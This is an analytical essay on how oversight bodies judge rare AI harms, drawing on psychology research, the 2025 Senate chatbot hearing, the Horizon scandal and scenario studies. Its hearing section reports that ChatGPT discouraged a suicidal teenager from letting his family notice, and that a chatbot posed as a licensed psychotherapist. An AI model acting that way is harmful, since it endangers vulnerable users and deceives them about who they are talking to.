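People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. In flood research, the difference remained after researchers accounted for how likely people thought another flood was, so experience does more than make another flood seem more likely.

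People may feel less on behalf of others than for themselves. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine that their taxi driver was drunk. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.7 and the average student's at 3.2, and they thought they were more likely than the average student to get out and walk. But they may just have considered themselves more sensible than average. An unpublished 1995 study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman is more relevant to officials. Anxious people chose safer options than other people did when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for somebody else.

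A legislator is voting on chatbots, and her briefing note has one line about injuries, which would happen to strangers two years from now. The hypothesis predicts that she will feel little about the injuries and give them little weight, whether or not she thinks about them abstractly.

### Paying to avoid a shock

Feelings respond much less to the probability of a harm than to its size. In several experiments, people waited for a shock of a stated size and probability while researchers measured their heart rate and the sweat on their skin. People reacted more strongly when they expected a bigger shock, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people react to a mental picture of the outcome, which looks the same whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

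In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked participants for the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful shock.

| Outcome to avoid | Offer at a 1% chance | Offer at a 99% chance | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 0.63 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 0.08 |

The last column is the elasticity to impact, with probability as the impact. It would be 1 if offers rose in proportion to the probability. For the shock, it is:

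ln(10/7) / ln(99/1) ≈ 0.08

If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. The participants offered 70 times as much. To avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, they offered five times the proportionate 20 cents.

Suppose a safety board reacted to numbers of victims as these people reacted to probabilities, and would spend $1 million to remove a fault that injures 800 people a year. For a fault that injures eight people a year, proportionate spending would be $10,000, but the board would spend about $55,000 if the fault were dull and about $700,000 if it were frightening. Since its budget is limited, the extra money might have to come from fixing dull faults that injure far more people. The board would therefore give too much weight to rare, frightening harms and too little to common, dull ones.

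The experiment supports the claim about vivid, rare harms much better than the claim about dull, common ones. People offered $18 to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20, only slightly less than the expected loss of $19.80. Cases such as flood insurance are better evidence that people neglect dull harms.

There are also reasons to doubt the 70-fold exaggeration. People can easily work out 1% of $20, but they have no usual price for a shock, so they may have made similar offers because they were guessing. A related result also failed to replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee had found that people preferred an unemotional prize to an emotional one when they were sure to get it, but preferred the emotional prize when the chance was small. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated that experiment in many laboratories, and FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* records a very small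 effect in the opposite direction (0.08 standard deviations). This replication weakens the general theory, but it concerned prizes, so it did not test whether people who fear a shock ignore its probability.

Fear's effect on later choices is doubtful too. In experiments with over 1,900 people, Alempaki tested whether reminders of good or bad experiences changed how much risk participants took. The reminders had no systematic effect, although people who felt better took more risk.

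Research on the affect heuristic has held up better. This heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it. Risky activities tend to have large benefits, because people would not put up with them otherwise. But when people learn that a technology is riskier than they thought, they also judge its benefits to be smaller. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) replicated this in two large studies. So a committee that has just heard about a seizure may also decide that the chatbot's medical answers are of little use, without hearing any evidence about their benefits.

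### Probability neglect and the rules it produces

People sometimes focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. Loewenstein and colleagues quote the argument that vivid images of what might go wrong produce intense emotions, which lead the public to demand protection. Governments respond by spending limited money on frightening but minor risks and too little on serious but dull ones, such as radon gas in homes. Sunstein estimated that a government that resisted these pressures would save tens of thousands of lives and tens of billions of dollars a year.

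Sunstein's remedy is cost-benefit analysis, which he compares to the US Senate's intended role of cooling the passions of the House of Representatives. The analysis can also raise concern, by drawing attention to a large risk that frightens nobody.

In Viscusi and Magat's study of insect spray, people were willing to pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, even though the second cut prevents twice as many poisonings. A committee with the same preference would eliminate a small risk, perhaps through a ban, rather than partly reduce a bigger one.

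One reply is that emotion contains information about severity that the numbers leave out. A score of 0.1 lost healthy years does not show that a man may lose his driving license and be afraid to take a bath alone. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues found that people can make bad choices when such feelings are missing. In their card game, two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional huge losses, which made them worse overall than two decks that paid $50. Healthy players began to show a stress reaction in their skin before drawing from the bad decks, but patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not. The patients understood the game and wanted to win, yet they returned to the bad decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt.

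Loewenstein and colleagues note, however, that the patients did badly because the frightening decks happened to be the worse ones. If those decks had paid more on average, the patients would have beaten the healthy players. Similarly, many employees have kept their retirement savings in bonds out of fear and missed the higher long-term returns on shares.

Another reply is that fear is itself a harm, because anxious people suffer whether or not the danger is real. Loewenstein and colleagues also think a democracy can't simply ignore what its citizens fear, so they want policy to reduce both real risks and unjustified fears.

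Sunstein's critics have a good case that feelings can help people judge a harm's severity, but he has a good case that feelings are a poor guide to its frequency. A member's dread doesn't help her judge whether a chatbot injures 8 people a year or 800. A body can consider feelings when it estimates severity and take the frequency from a count, but people don't separate the two without help. In an experiment by Johnson and Tversky, people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of deaths from unrelated causes, such as floods and disease. Members should therefore write down their frequency estimates before they hear anything upsetting.

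### Learning about a risk from one's own cases

A parent who reads about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis may learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterward. A doctor has access to the same figure, but has probably given the vaccine to hundreds of children without seeing a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, suggest that this difference could be why the two disagree about whether to vaccinate.

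They tested the idea with 100 students in Israel. Half read descriptions of pairs of gambles that listed every outcome and its probability. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons for each pair, one for each gamble. Each click on a button showed a random outcome from its gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

One pair offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who read the description and 72% of those who learned by clicking the buttons. This difference between the groups, called the description-experience gap, averaged 36 percentage points over all six pairs. Students who read the probabilities chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who learned by clicking chose as if rare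 events were less likely.

The students who clicked had not seen much. The median was 15 clicks per pair, or about seven per button, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

In the pair above, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent outcomes also seemed to influence choices more than earlier ones, since the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of choices and the first half predicted 59%.

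Later evidence shows a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, but it nearly disappeared on one of the two measures when both options were risky. This last result matters for oversight bodies because they often choose between two risks, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice and the loss of its good advice.

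### How much of the gap is sampling error

Some researchers think the gap reveals little about psychology. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error causes it, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). People with small samples usually see a rare event less often than its true probability implies, so they may be responding sensibly to what they saw. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for sampling error.

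Wulff and colleagues found that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the choices where people decided how much to sample, at least one possible outcome never appeared. But the gap remained when experimenters reduced or removed the error, for example by making people draw 100 times. It averaged 14.8 points in those experiments, compared with 9.7 overall, probably because most studies include a safe option, for which the usual gap is about 20.

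Two experiments removed the error by showing some people a written description of exactly what others had sampled. The gap fell to about 5 points in one and 10 in the other. Even these results are hard to interpret, because if the sampler never saw the rare event, the description presents a trivial choice, such as one between a certain 3 and a certain 0. Everyone then picks the same option however they learned about it.

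It is also unclear whether people underweight the rare events they do see. Wulff and colleagues list 32 analyses of how people weight outcomes they learned about from experience. Twelve found underweighting of rare events, 14 found overweighting, and the rest found something in between or were inconclusive. The importance of recent outcomes is also uncertain, because recency had an effect only when people chose when to stop sampling. The safest assumption for a briefer is therefore that members mainly misjudge failures they have never seen.

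The experiments are also much simpler than oversight. Most use repeated choices between two options with numerical feedback (Olschewski, 2023, *The Future of Decisions From Experience*). A regulator instead gets complaint letters and audit reports, sometimes months late. Hertwig and colleagues counted events with probabilities up to 20% as rare, whereas a serious AI failure might happen once in a thousand deployments.

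### Five hundred deployments without a failure

At that rate, sampling error can be severe even for someone with plenty of experience. Suppose a system that hospitals use to set drug doses fails badly in 1 of every 1,000 deployments, and a regulator has followed 500 of them. If failures are independent, the chance that she has seen none is:

(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The regulator has a 30% chance of having seen exactly one failure, which would suggest a rate of 1 in 500, twice the true rate. She has a 9% chance of having seen more. If many regulators each followed 500 deployments, the average of their estimates would be about right, but most of them would have seen no failures.

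She can work out what her record rules out by finding the failure rate p at which 500 clean deployments in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006

Her record is therefore consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, six times the true rate. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. If there are 50,000 deployments in the country, she can't rule out 300 failures, although the true number is about 50. She would need to follow about 3,000 deployments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

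This assumes that she hears about every failure. If only one in 27 is reported to her, as in the earlier example of chatbot injuries, her chance of a spotless record rises to 98%. The upper limit also rises to about 16%, because 500 deployments without a reported failure are then weak evidence that none failed. The limit is also too low if the deployments resemble one another. If 500 hospitals use the system only for adults, she learns almost nothing about its errors with children.

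Pooling experience helps a great deal. If each of 12 members has followed a different 500 deployments, about seven members will have seen no failure. Together they have followed 6,000 deployments and should have seen about six failures, and the chance that they have seen none is about 0.25%. A meeting at which each member lists the failures she knows of could therefore correct most of the error.

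Legislators who don't follow AI deployments may still find their own use of chatbots reassuring. One who has asked a chatbot 500 questions without trouble might conclude that it is safe. But if none of her questions was about stopping epilepsy medicine, she has no evidence about that danger.

### What to expect of a distant body

The risk-as-feelings hypothesis predicts that distance itself lowers the weight people give a harm, because remote events usually stir weaker feelings. In research on the description-experience gap, the weight depends instead on how people learned about the harm. A legislator far from a system may overweight a rare failure because she has only read its probability, while a regulator who works with the system every week may underweight it because she has never seen it fail.

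| What a member knows about the harm | Prediction from feelings | Prediction from the description-experience gap |
|---|---|---|
| A dry figure for a rare harm | Too little weight | Too much weight |
| Many cases of her own, with no failure | Too little weight | Too little weight |
| A serious failure among her few recent cases | Too much weight | Too much weight |
| A dry figure for a common harm | Too little weight | Somewhat too little weight |

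The predictions conflict when people get only a dry figure for a rare harm, as most legislators do. People overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, even though that loss stirs little feeling, which favors the description-experience account. But they were thinking about their own money, while legislators decide for strangers, and the study of anxious people suggests that feelings may have less influence on choices made for others. None of these experiments shows what a legislator would do.

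A briefer can look for clues within one body by giving every member the same figure and asking how many deployments each has followed and how many of those failed. If the members who have followed many deployments and seen no failures give the harm the least weight, the obvious remedy is to pool the members' cases. If members who have followed no deployments also give it little weight, weak feelings are a more likely cause. More cases would then help little, and the members may need to understand better what the injury is like.

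## Taking testimony from victims and witnesses

A person injured by a chatbot can tell members what the injury is like. A witness can also supply facts that a count of injuries leaves out. A regulator who knows there are 800 injuries a year may still not know how a chatbot's answer leads to a seizure, or which safeguard should have prevented it.

The man with epilepsy could tell a committee that the chatbot never asked which drug he was taking and never told him to call his doctor. The regulator could then ask the company why its chatbot gives schedules without knowing the drug. The man's account of his life since the seizure might also lead the committee to reconsider the severity figure of 0.1 lost years of healthy life. But his testimony would not help them judge how common such injuries are.

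### Cruz's experiments on Chilean politicians

Politicians may not separate those two kinds of judgment. In *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, Cruz (2025) tested how about 300 elected officials in Chile responded to episodic information, meaning an account of one person's experience. Roughly one in nine of the approximately 2,700 officials he contacted gave usable answers, and 93% of these respondents held local office.

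In the main experiment, each politician read a few lines about a public hospital. Half read that a patient called Jorge had been treated badly and would never go back, but that only about 1% of the hospital's users complained. The other half read that Jorge's care had been excellent, but that about 20% of users complained. On a scale from 1 to 10, the politicians rated the hospital with the bad story and 1% complaints 4.3 on average, compared with 6.8 for the one with the good story and 20% complaints.

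Cruz gave the same texts to 1,325 members of the public, who reacted much as the politicians had. Politicians were slightly harsher after the bad story (4.3, compared with 4.8 for the public and 5.0 for people with higher education), but this was the only hint of a difference. Holding office evidently did not make people less swayed by a single story.

In another experiment, politicians remembered a story better than a percentage, though they remembered neither well. At the start of the survey, some read about Juan's bad experience with the tax service, while others read what percentage of its users complained. After some unrelated questions, they wrote down what they remembered. Coders scored each answer 0 for nothing relevant, 1 for a vague memory and 2 for a specific one. Answers averaged 0.79 for the story and 0.59 for the percentage.

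In the last experiment, politicians chose which of two newspaper articles to read, one about wildfires and one about drought. Cruz varied which headline quoted a victim and which described the general problem. This made no significant difference, and about 80% chose the drought article either way. Drought may have interested them so much more that the wording could have little effect.

Cruz concludes that politicians ignore statistics when they assess a policy. The hospital experiment can't show this, because the story and the complaint rate changed together. If the two effects simply add up, then:

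difference in scores = effect of the story − effect of the complaint rate = 2.5

Many pairs of effects fit that equation:

| Effect of a good story instead of a bad one | Effect of 1% complaints instead of 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 0 points | 2.5 |
| 4 points | 1.5 points | 2.5 |
| 6 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 |

Politicians ignore the complaint rate only in the top row. In the bottom row they care a lot about it, but even more about Jorge. Four groups, one for each combination of story and rate, would have separated the effects. Cruz thought he had too few politicians for that, and he acknowledges he can't measure either effect on its own. The story also always came before the rate.

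The experiment has no correct answer either, since nobody can say what score a hospital with 1% complaints deserves. We can still ask whether the politicians ranked the two hospitals correctly. Jorge is one patient, and the complaint rate covers everyone, so the hospital with fewer complaints should normally score higher. But the text attributed the rate to the hospital, and a politician may have good reason to distrust an institution's account of its own complaints. The politicians also had no benchmark. The surveys Cruz used found that about 17% of Chilean patients are dissatisfied with their treatment, so a rate of 20% could seem ordinary.

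A cautious reading is that a vivid case can outweigh a statistic that points the other way, at least for a few minutes. Cruz notes that officials usually have more time and more sources, which could shrink the effect. But a delay might also increase the story's influence relative to the statistic's. He cites research on the public in which the effect of statistics on beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the effect of stories faded by 32%.

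### The Senate hearing on chatbots

On September 16, 2025, three parents testified to a US Senate subcommittee about what chatbots had done to their children (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after long use of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. The third parent, a mother who testified as Jane Doe, has a teenage son who also used Character.AI. He now lives in a treatment center, where staff watch him constantly.

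Their testimony was most useful in showing which safeguards had failed. ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, so it had detected the danger. But the conversation continued, and when he wanted his family to notice and stop him, the chatbot discouraged him from letting them find out. A regulator who knows this can ask what a chatbot does after it gives out a hotline number. The yearly count that California's SB 243 requires would include only the referrals from Adam's conversations, not what the chatbot said afterward.

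Jane Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts. The app store rated the service as suitable for ages 12 and up. Her testimony is good evidence that the controls available to a careful parent were not always enough. Garcia testified that nothing in the service alerted an adult when Sewell wrote about suicide, and that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychotherapist.

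The companies dispute the parents' view of the cause. OpenAI has since argued in court that it did not cause Adam's death and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides therefore agree that ChatGPT made these referrals but disagree about how the rest of the conversation affected him.

Senator Dick Durbin credited earlier witnesses with making the committee's members care about children's safety online. He said that once members heard about families' tragedies, "what was an issue far away came close to home". This is the clearest statement from a legislator that testimony makes a distant harm feel closer. But it is one senator's recollection, given in front of grieving parents, and it describes how members felt and voted, not whether they judged the size of the problem correctly.

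The hearing offered them little help with that. Garcia said her son's case was not rare. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, called the known deaths the tip of the iceberg and cited a poll in which three in four teenagers had used AI companions. That figure measures exposure, which is the first term in an estimate of harm, but none of the opening statements estimated how many teenagers chatbots had injured. No witness spoke for users whom a chatbot had helped. The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, had invited the companies, but none came.

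### What came after the hearing, and what came before

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act the following month. According to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. The full Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that Hawley shared testimony from families before the vote. According to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), more than 400 parents had written to the committee, and Garcia and Maria Raine, Adam's mother, were in the room.

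The parents' testimony in September 2025 may not have produced the bill on its own, because much was already under way. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) reported before the hearing that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into seven chatbot providers. All three families had already sued. In 2024 the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which mainly concerns social media, by 91 votes to 3, so most senators needed little persuading that technology companies could harm children.

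States had also begun passing chatbot laws without waiting for Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists five that enacted them in 2025. Utah and New York did so in the spring, and California's legislature passed its bill, SB 243, days before the hearing. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 11 states had such laws and Hawaii was about to join them. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

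The parents may have sped up some of these laws or influenced their contents. Garcia asked for an age limit of 18, and the GUARD Act would set one for AI companions. But Torney asked for the same limit at the same hearing, and Hawley might have proposed it anyway. To isolate the effect of testimony, a researcher would need to compare similar legislatures, some of which heard from families and some of which didn't, largely by chance.

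McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) that companies were also influencing the text of the bills. Jane Doe asked senators to protect families' right to sue, but several of the state bills that Transformer compared would have restricted it. Witnesses can help put a harm on the agenda and still have little say over the wording of the law.

By the fall of 2026, more than a year after a hearing at which every senator who spoke supported the parents, the main result in Congress was a set of unfinished bills. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June. On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee also advanced other bills, some of them covering chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according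 to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. On October 9, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not agreed on the competing bills. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

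### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In Britain, victims of faulty Post Office software described the harm for years before Parliament acted, though it then passed a law quickly. From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting program called Horizon, which was not AI. Horizon sometimes wrongly showed that money was missing from a branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, mostly for theft or false accounting.

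*Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters had sued, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In February 2022, a public inquiry began hearings on the human impact, where subpostmasters described prison, bankruptcy and the loss of their health. But by the start of 2024, courts had still overturned fewer than 100 convictions.

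The broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about the subpostmasters, on the first four evenings of January 2024. On January 10, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear those convicted. Parliament passed it in May, quashing hundreds of convictions at once.

Ministers could have learned nearly everything in the drama from the judgments and the inquiry. The drama mainly made more voters know and care about the convictions, which gave ministers a reason to act with a general election due within about a year. This suggests that weak incentives had delayed a remedy more than any lack of information or vividness had, so more testimony at a hearing few people watched would probably have achieved little.

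This sequence is weaker evidence against testimony than it looks. The inquiry's chair heard the witnesses but had no power to quash a conviction. In March 2022, weeks after the hearings began, the government promised more compensation to the people who had sued, so the testimony may have helped. In December 2023, an official advisory board had also recommended overturning all the convictions, and a law might eventually have followed without the drama.

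Public pressure also doesn't make judgments more accurate. The 2024 law cleared people without case-by-case review, and ministers accepted that some of them might be guilty. That risk was probably worth taking, because individual appeals were so slow that some victims were dying before their turn came. Dutch officials seem to have overcorrected at greater expense when they paid thousands of parents whom the benefits scandal had not harmed.

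### Choosing and checking witnesses

A committee usually hears from people who ask to speak or whom a lawyer or campaign group puts forward. All three parents at the Senate hearing had lawsuits against the companies. This makes their cases a poor sample of people harmed, though it doesn't make their accounts less true. Cruz cites research showing that people who contact politicians tend to have more money, confidence and connections than average.

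A briefer should draw witnesses from an incident register, a list of people with confirmed injuries, including those who never asked to testify. If the register covers only injuries reported to the regulator, it will mostly contain people who knew how to complain, so staff should add cases from hospital and court records. They can then invite people chosen at random and record how many decline.

A purely random draw can miss the worst cases. Suppose 40 of the 800 yearly injuries are fatal, which is 5%, and the committee has time for six cases. The chance that none of the six is a death is:

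0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

A better method would be to draw one case from the deaths and five from the other injuries. The chair would then need to tell members that deaths make up one in six of the cases they will hear but one in 20 of all the injuries.

Staff should check each account against the system's logs before the hearing. The logs can show what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it and whether a warning appeared. Jane Doe, for example, matched her son's first self-harm to the date of a particular exchange. Staff need the whole conversation, because short excerpts like those on the posters at the hearing can make a chatbot look better or worse than it was.

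Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in six months, about six times as often as Adam did. Anyone with the chat logs can check that count, but interpreting it would require separating protective messages from harmful ones, because a referral to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

Families often can't get the logs. Garcia's lawyers have seen her son's last messages, but she has not, because the company claims they are trade secrets. After the hearing, Raine (2025) argued in *Questions for the Record* that companies should not be able to use fine print to hide evidence of harm to children. A body with legal powers can demand the records and let an independent reader examine them in private. If it lacks those powers, it should tell its members which parts of an account nobody could check.

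Just before each witness speaks, the chair should state how typical the case is. Before the man with epilepsy speaks, the chair might say, "About 800 people a year are seriously injured after following this kind of advice. About 300 of them have seizures, and most recover within a month." His testimony may give members reason to change their view of how bad a seizure is, or of which safeguard would have prevented his, but members who accept the figure of 800 have no reason to raise it, because he is already counted in it.

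The committee should also hear from people whom the system helped, such as a woman whose chatbot recognized the signs of a stroke and told her to call an ambulance. These people are harder to find, since someone who avoided an injury may never know it. A company will suggest some, but staff should choose and check them the same way they do victims, so that members don't compare an ordinary injury with the best rescue the company could find.

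Testifying can hurt witnesses. Durbin apologized to the parents for making them relive their losses. Jane Doe testified that after she sued Character.AI, the company compelled her son to give evidence, even though those treating him had advised against it. Once staff have confirmed their identities, witnesses should be able to testify in writing, in private or under another name. They should see any messages that members plan to display and be free to withdraw at any point. In cases of suicide or self-harm, the committee should keep the method out of the public record, because publishing it can endanger other people.

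### Unrepresentative cases, faulty memories and narrow laws

Even with a register, a few cases can dominate. Garcia and Matthew Raine spoke at the hearing in 2025, and Garcia and Maria Raine attended the committee vote in 2026. The Raines were still campaigning that August, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026). They have every right to do so, but a senator who meets the same two families several times may feel that she has heard of many cases. Staff can prevent this double counting by keeping a list of separate cases. Cruz's results suggest that stating the true frequency may not always be enough, so members should also explain any change from the estimates they wrote down beforehand.

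Memory is unreliable even in honest witnesses. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32% of those students remembered seeing some, compared with 14% of students who had heard "hit" instead.

Hindsight can also change what an event seems to mean. Raine recalled that Adam avoided him in the last month of his life. At the time he thought Adam was angry with him, and he saw it as a warning sign only later. He was careful to separate his impression at the time from his later interpretation, but many witnesses would not be.

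Listeners can also get testimony wrong. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI had argued that a contract capped its liability at $100. When Senator Hawley asked whether the company had offered her $100, she agreed, and another senator repeated later that afternoon that it had made the offer. Staff can use logs and documents to correct many such errors. They should not discard a whole account over a wrong detail, because a witness who gets dates wrong may still be right about what happened.

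A law written around one case can miss similar harms. Britain's 2024 law cleared people convicted because of Horizon, but not those convicted because of Capture, an earlier Post Office program that also had faults. It left in place the legal presumption that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. That presumption had made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves.

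A narrow set of cases can also produce a law that restricts too much. Civil liberties groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns against moral panic and blanket bans, and recommends parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Technology companies partly fund Ambrose's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

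Staff can test a draft law by applying it to several different cases. For the GUARD Act, the exercise might look like this (the last two cases are invented):

| Case | Main effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| Sewell, 14, who used a companion chatbot | The company could not offer it to him |
| Adam, 16, who used a general-purpose chatbot | Possible criminal penalties, if prosecutors could show that the chatbot solicited self-harm |
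| The man with epilepsy | The chatbot would have to tell him that it is not a professional |
| A lonely girl of 17 whose AI companion persuades her to see a doctor | She would lose the companion |

The bill would help most in cases that closely resemble the testimony. Raine saw this problem himself and told senators that he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son. Supporters can reply that children need protection most, and that passing a narrow law is better than failing to pass a broad one. That defense is reasonable, provided members know which injuries the law would not address and how many there are.

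## Writing a concrete scenario

A concrete scenario is a detailed account of how a harm could unfold. Unlike testimony, it can cover a harm that hasn't happened yet, such as a faulty update that gives thousands of users the same bad advice. It can also cover a failure too rare to have witnesses, or one that involves several institutions and that no single witness sees in full. The man with epilepsy could tell a committee what the chatbot wrote, but not how the company had tested it or why the hospital never reported his seizure.

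When a good witness exists, a scenario is the weaker choice, because its writer decides what happens in it.

### Stories about one's own life

Scenarios can make a risk feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps people write stories about their own lives during a policy failure. Each participant first describes their circumstances. One language model writes how the event begins for that person, a second predicts its effects and a third turns both into a plot. The participant sees only the opening and continues it for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, a fourth model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

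One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to US science funding. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life.

About a third of the participants in each experiment wrote these stories. Another third read an expert's story on the same topic, which tested whether writing about one's own life has more effect than reading. The rest used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, which tested whether writing itself changes people's answers. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

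| Outcome | Topic | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the risk feels | Satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Support for the policy | Satellite attack | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.38 means a randomly chosen person who wrote a story would feel closer to the risk than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time.

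The 0.16 for science funding is weak evidence. The expert's story was about a girl who recovered from cancer thanks to research, not about a funding cut, and its readers ended up slightly less supportive than people who had written about topics such as celebrities. The satellite comparison is fairer because the expert's story described a similar attack. Writers rated the importance of satellite cybersecurity to them at 83 out of 100 on average, and readers rated it at 72.

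Among people who knew little about science funding, writing raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but it had no effect on people who knew more. In the satellite experiment, the effect was 0.68 for people who knew little and 0.47 for people who knew more, a gap that could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer views about science funding, which got about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, but they did not test this directly.

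A legislator who is new to chatbots may therefore respond more strongly to a scenario than a regulator who has worked on chatbots for years would. But the legislator's estimate was not necessarily further from the reference value.

### Why closer is not better calibrated

Nobody in either experiment estimated how likely an attack was or how many patients the cuts would harm, so we can't tell whether feeling closer to a risk made people judge it more accurately.

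Participants chose what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. On average, people who wrote about the cuts chose 19.4%, readers chose 17.2%, and people who wrote about something unrelated chose 16.8%. The agency gets less than 1%. Participants were stating a preference, so their answers can't be false, but the answers suggest that few people in any group had the real budget in mind.

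A scenario can also change attitudes without seeming believable. Participants complained most often that the satellite stories were implausible, and one called theirs "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet support for the policy rose more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the software to make an invented risk feel close.

The satellite stories did teach some people how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card. About a third of the favorable comments came from people who had noticed this. An official can learn about similar hidden connections from a scenario. But some participants complained that their story never explained how an attack caused the disruption or how policy could prevent it. Officials also decide for other people, so a briefer should set the story in the life of a likely victim and include the institutions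 that could have intervened.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he had a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did, though the students had learned nothing new about the candidates. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

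In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted.

A committee that spends an hour imagining a chatbot disaster may raise its estimate of how likely one is, even if the briefer presents no evidence. Imagining a good outcome could lower the estimate with just as little justification, which is a reason to describe both.

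### Why details mislead

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. If A and B are two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging the combination more likely than one of its parts.

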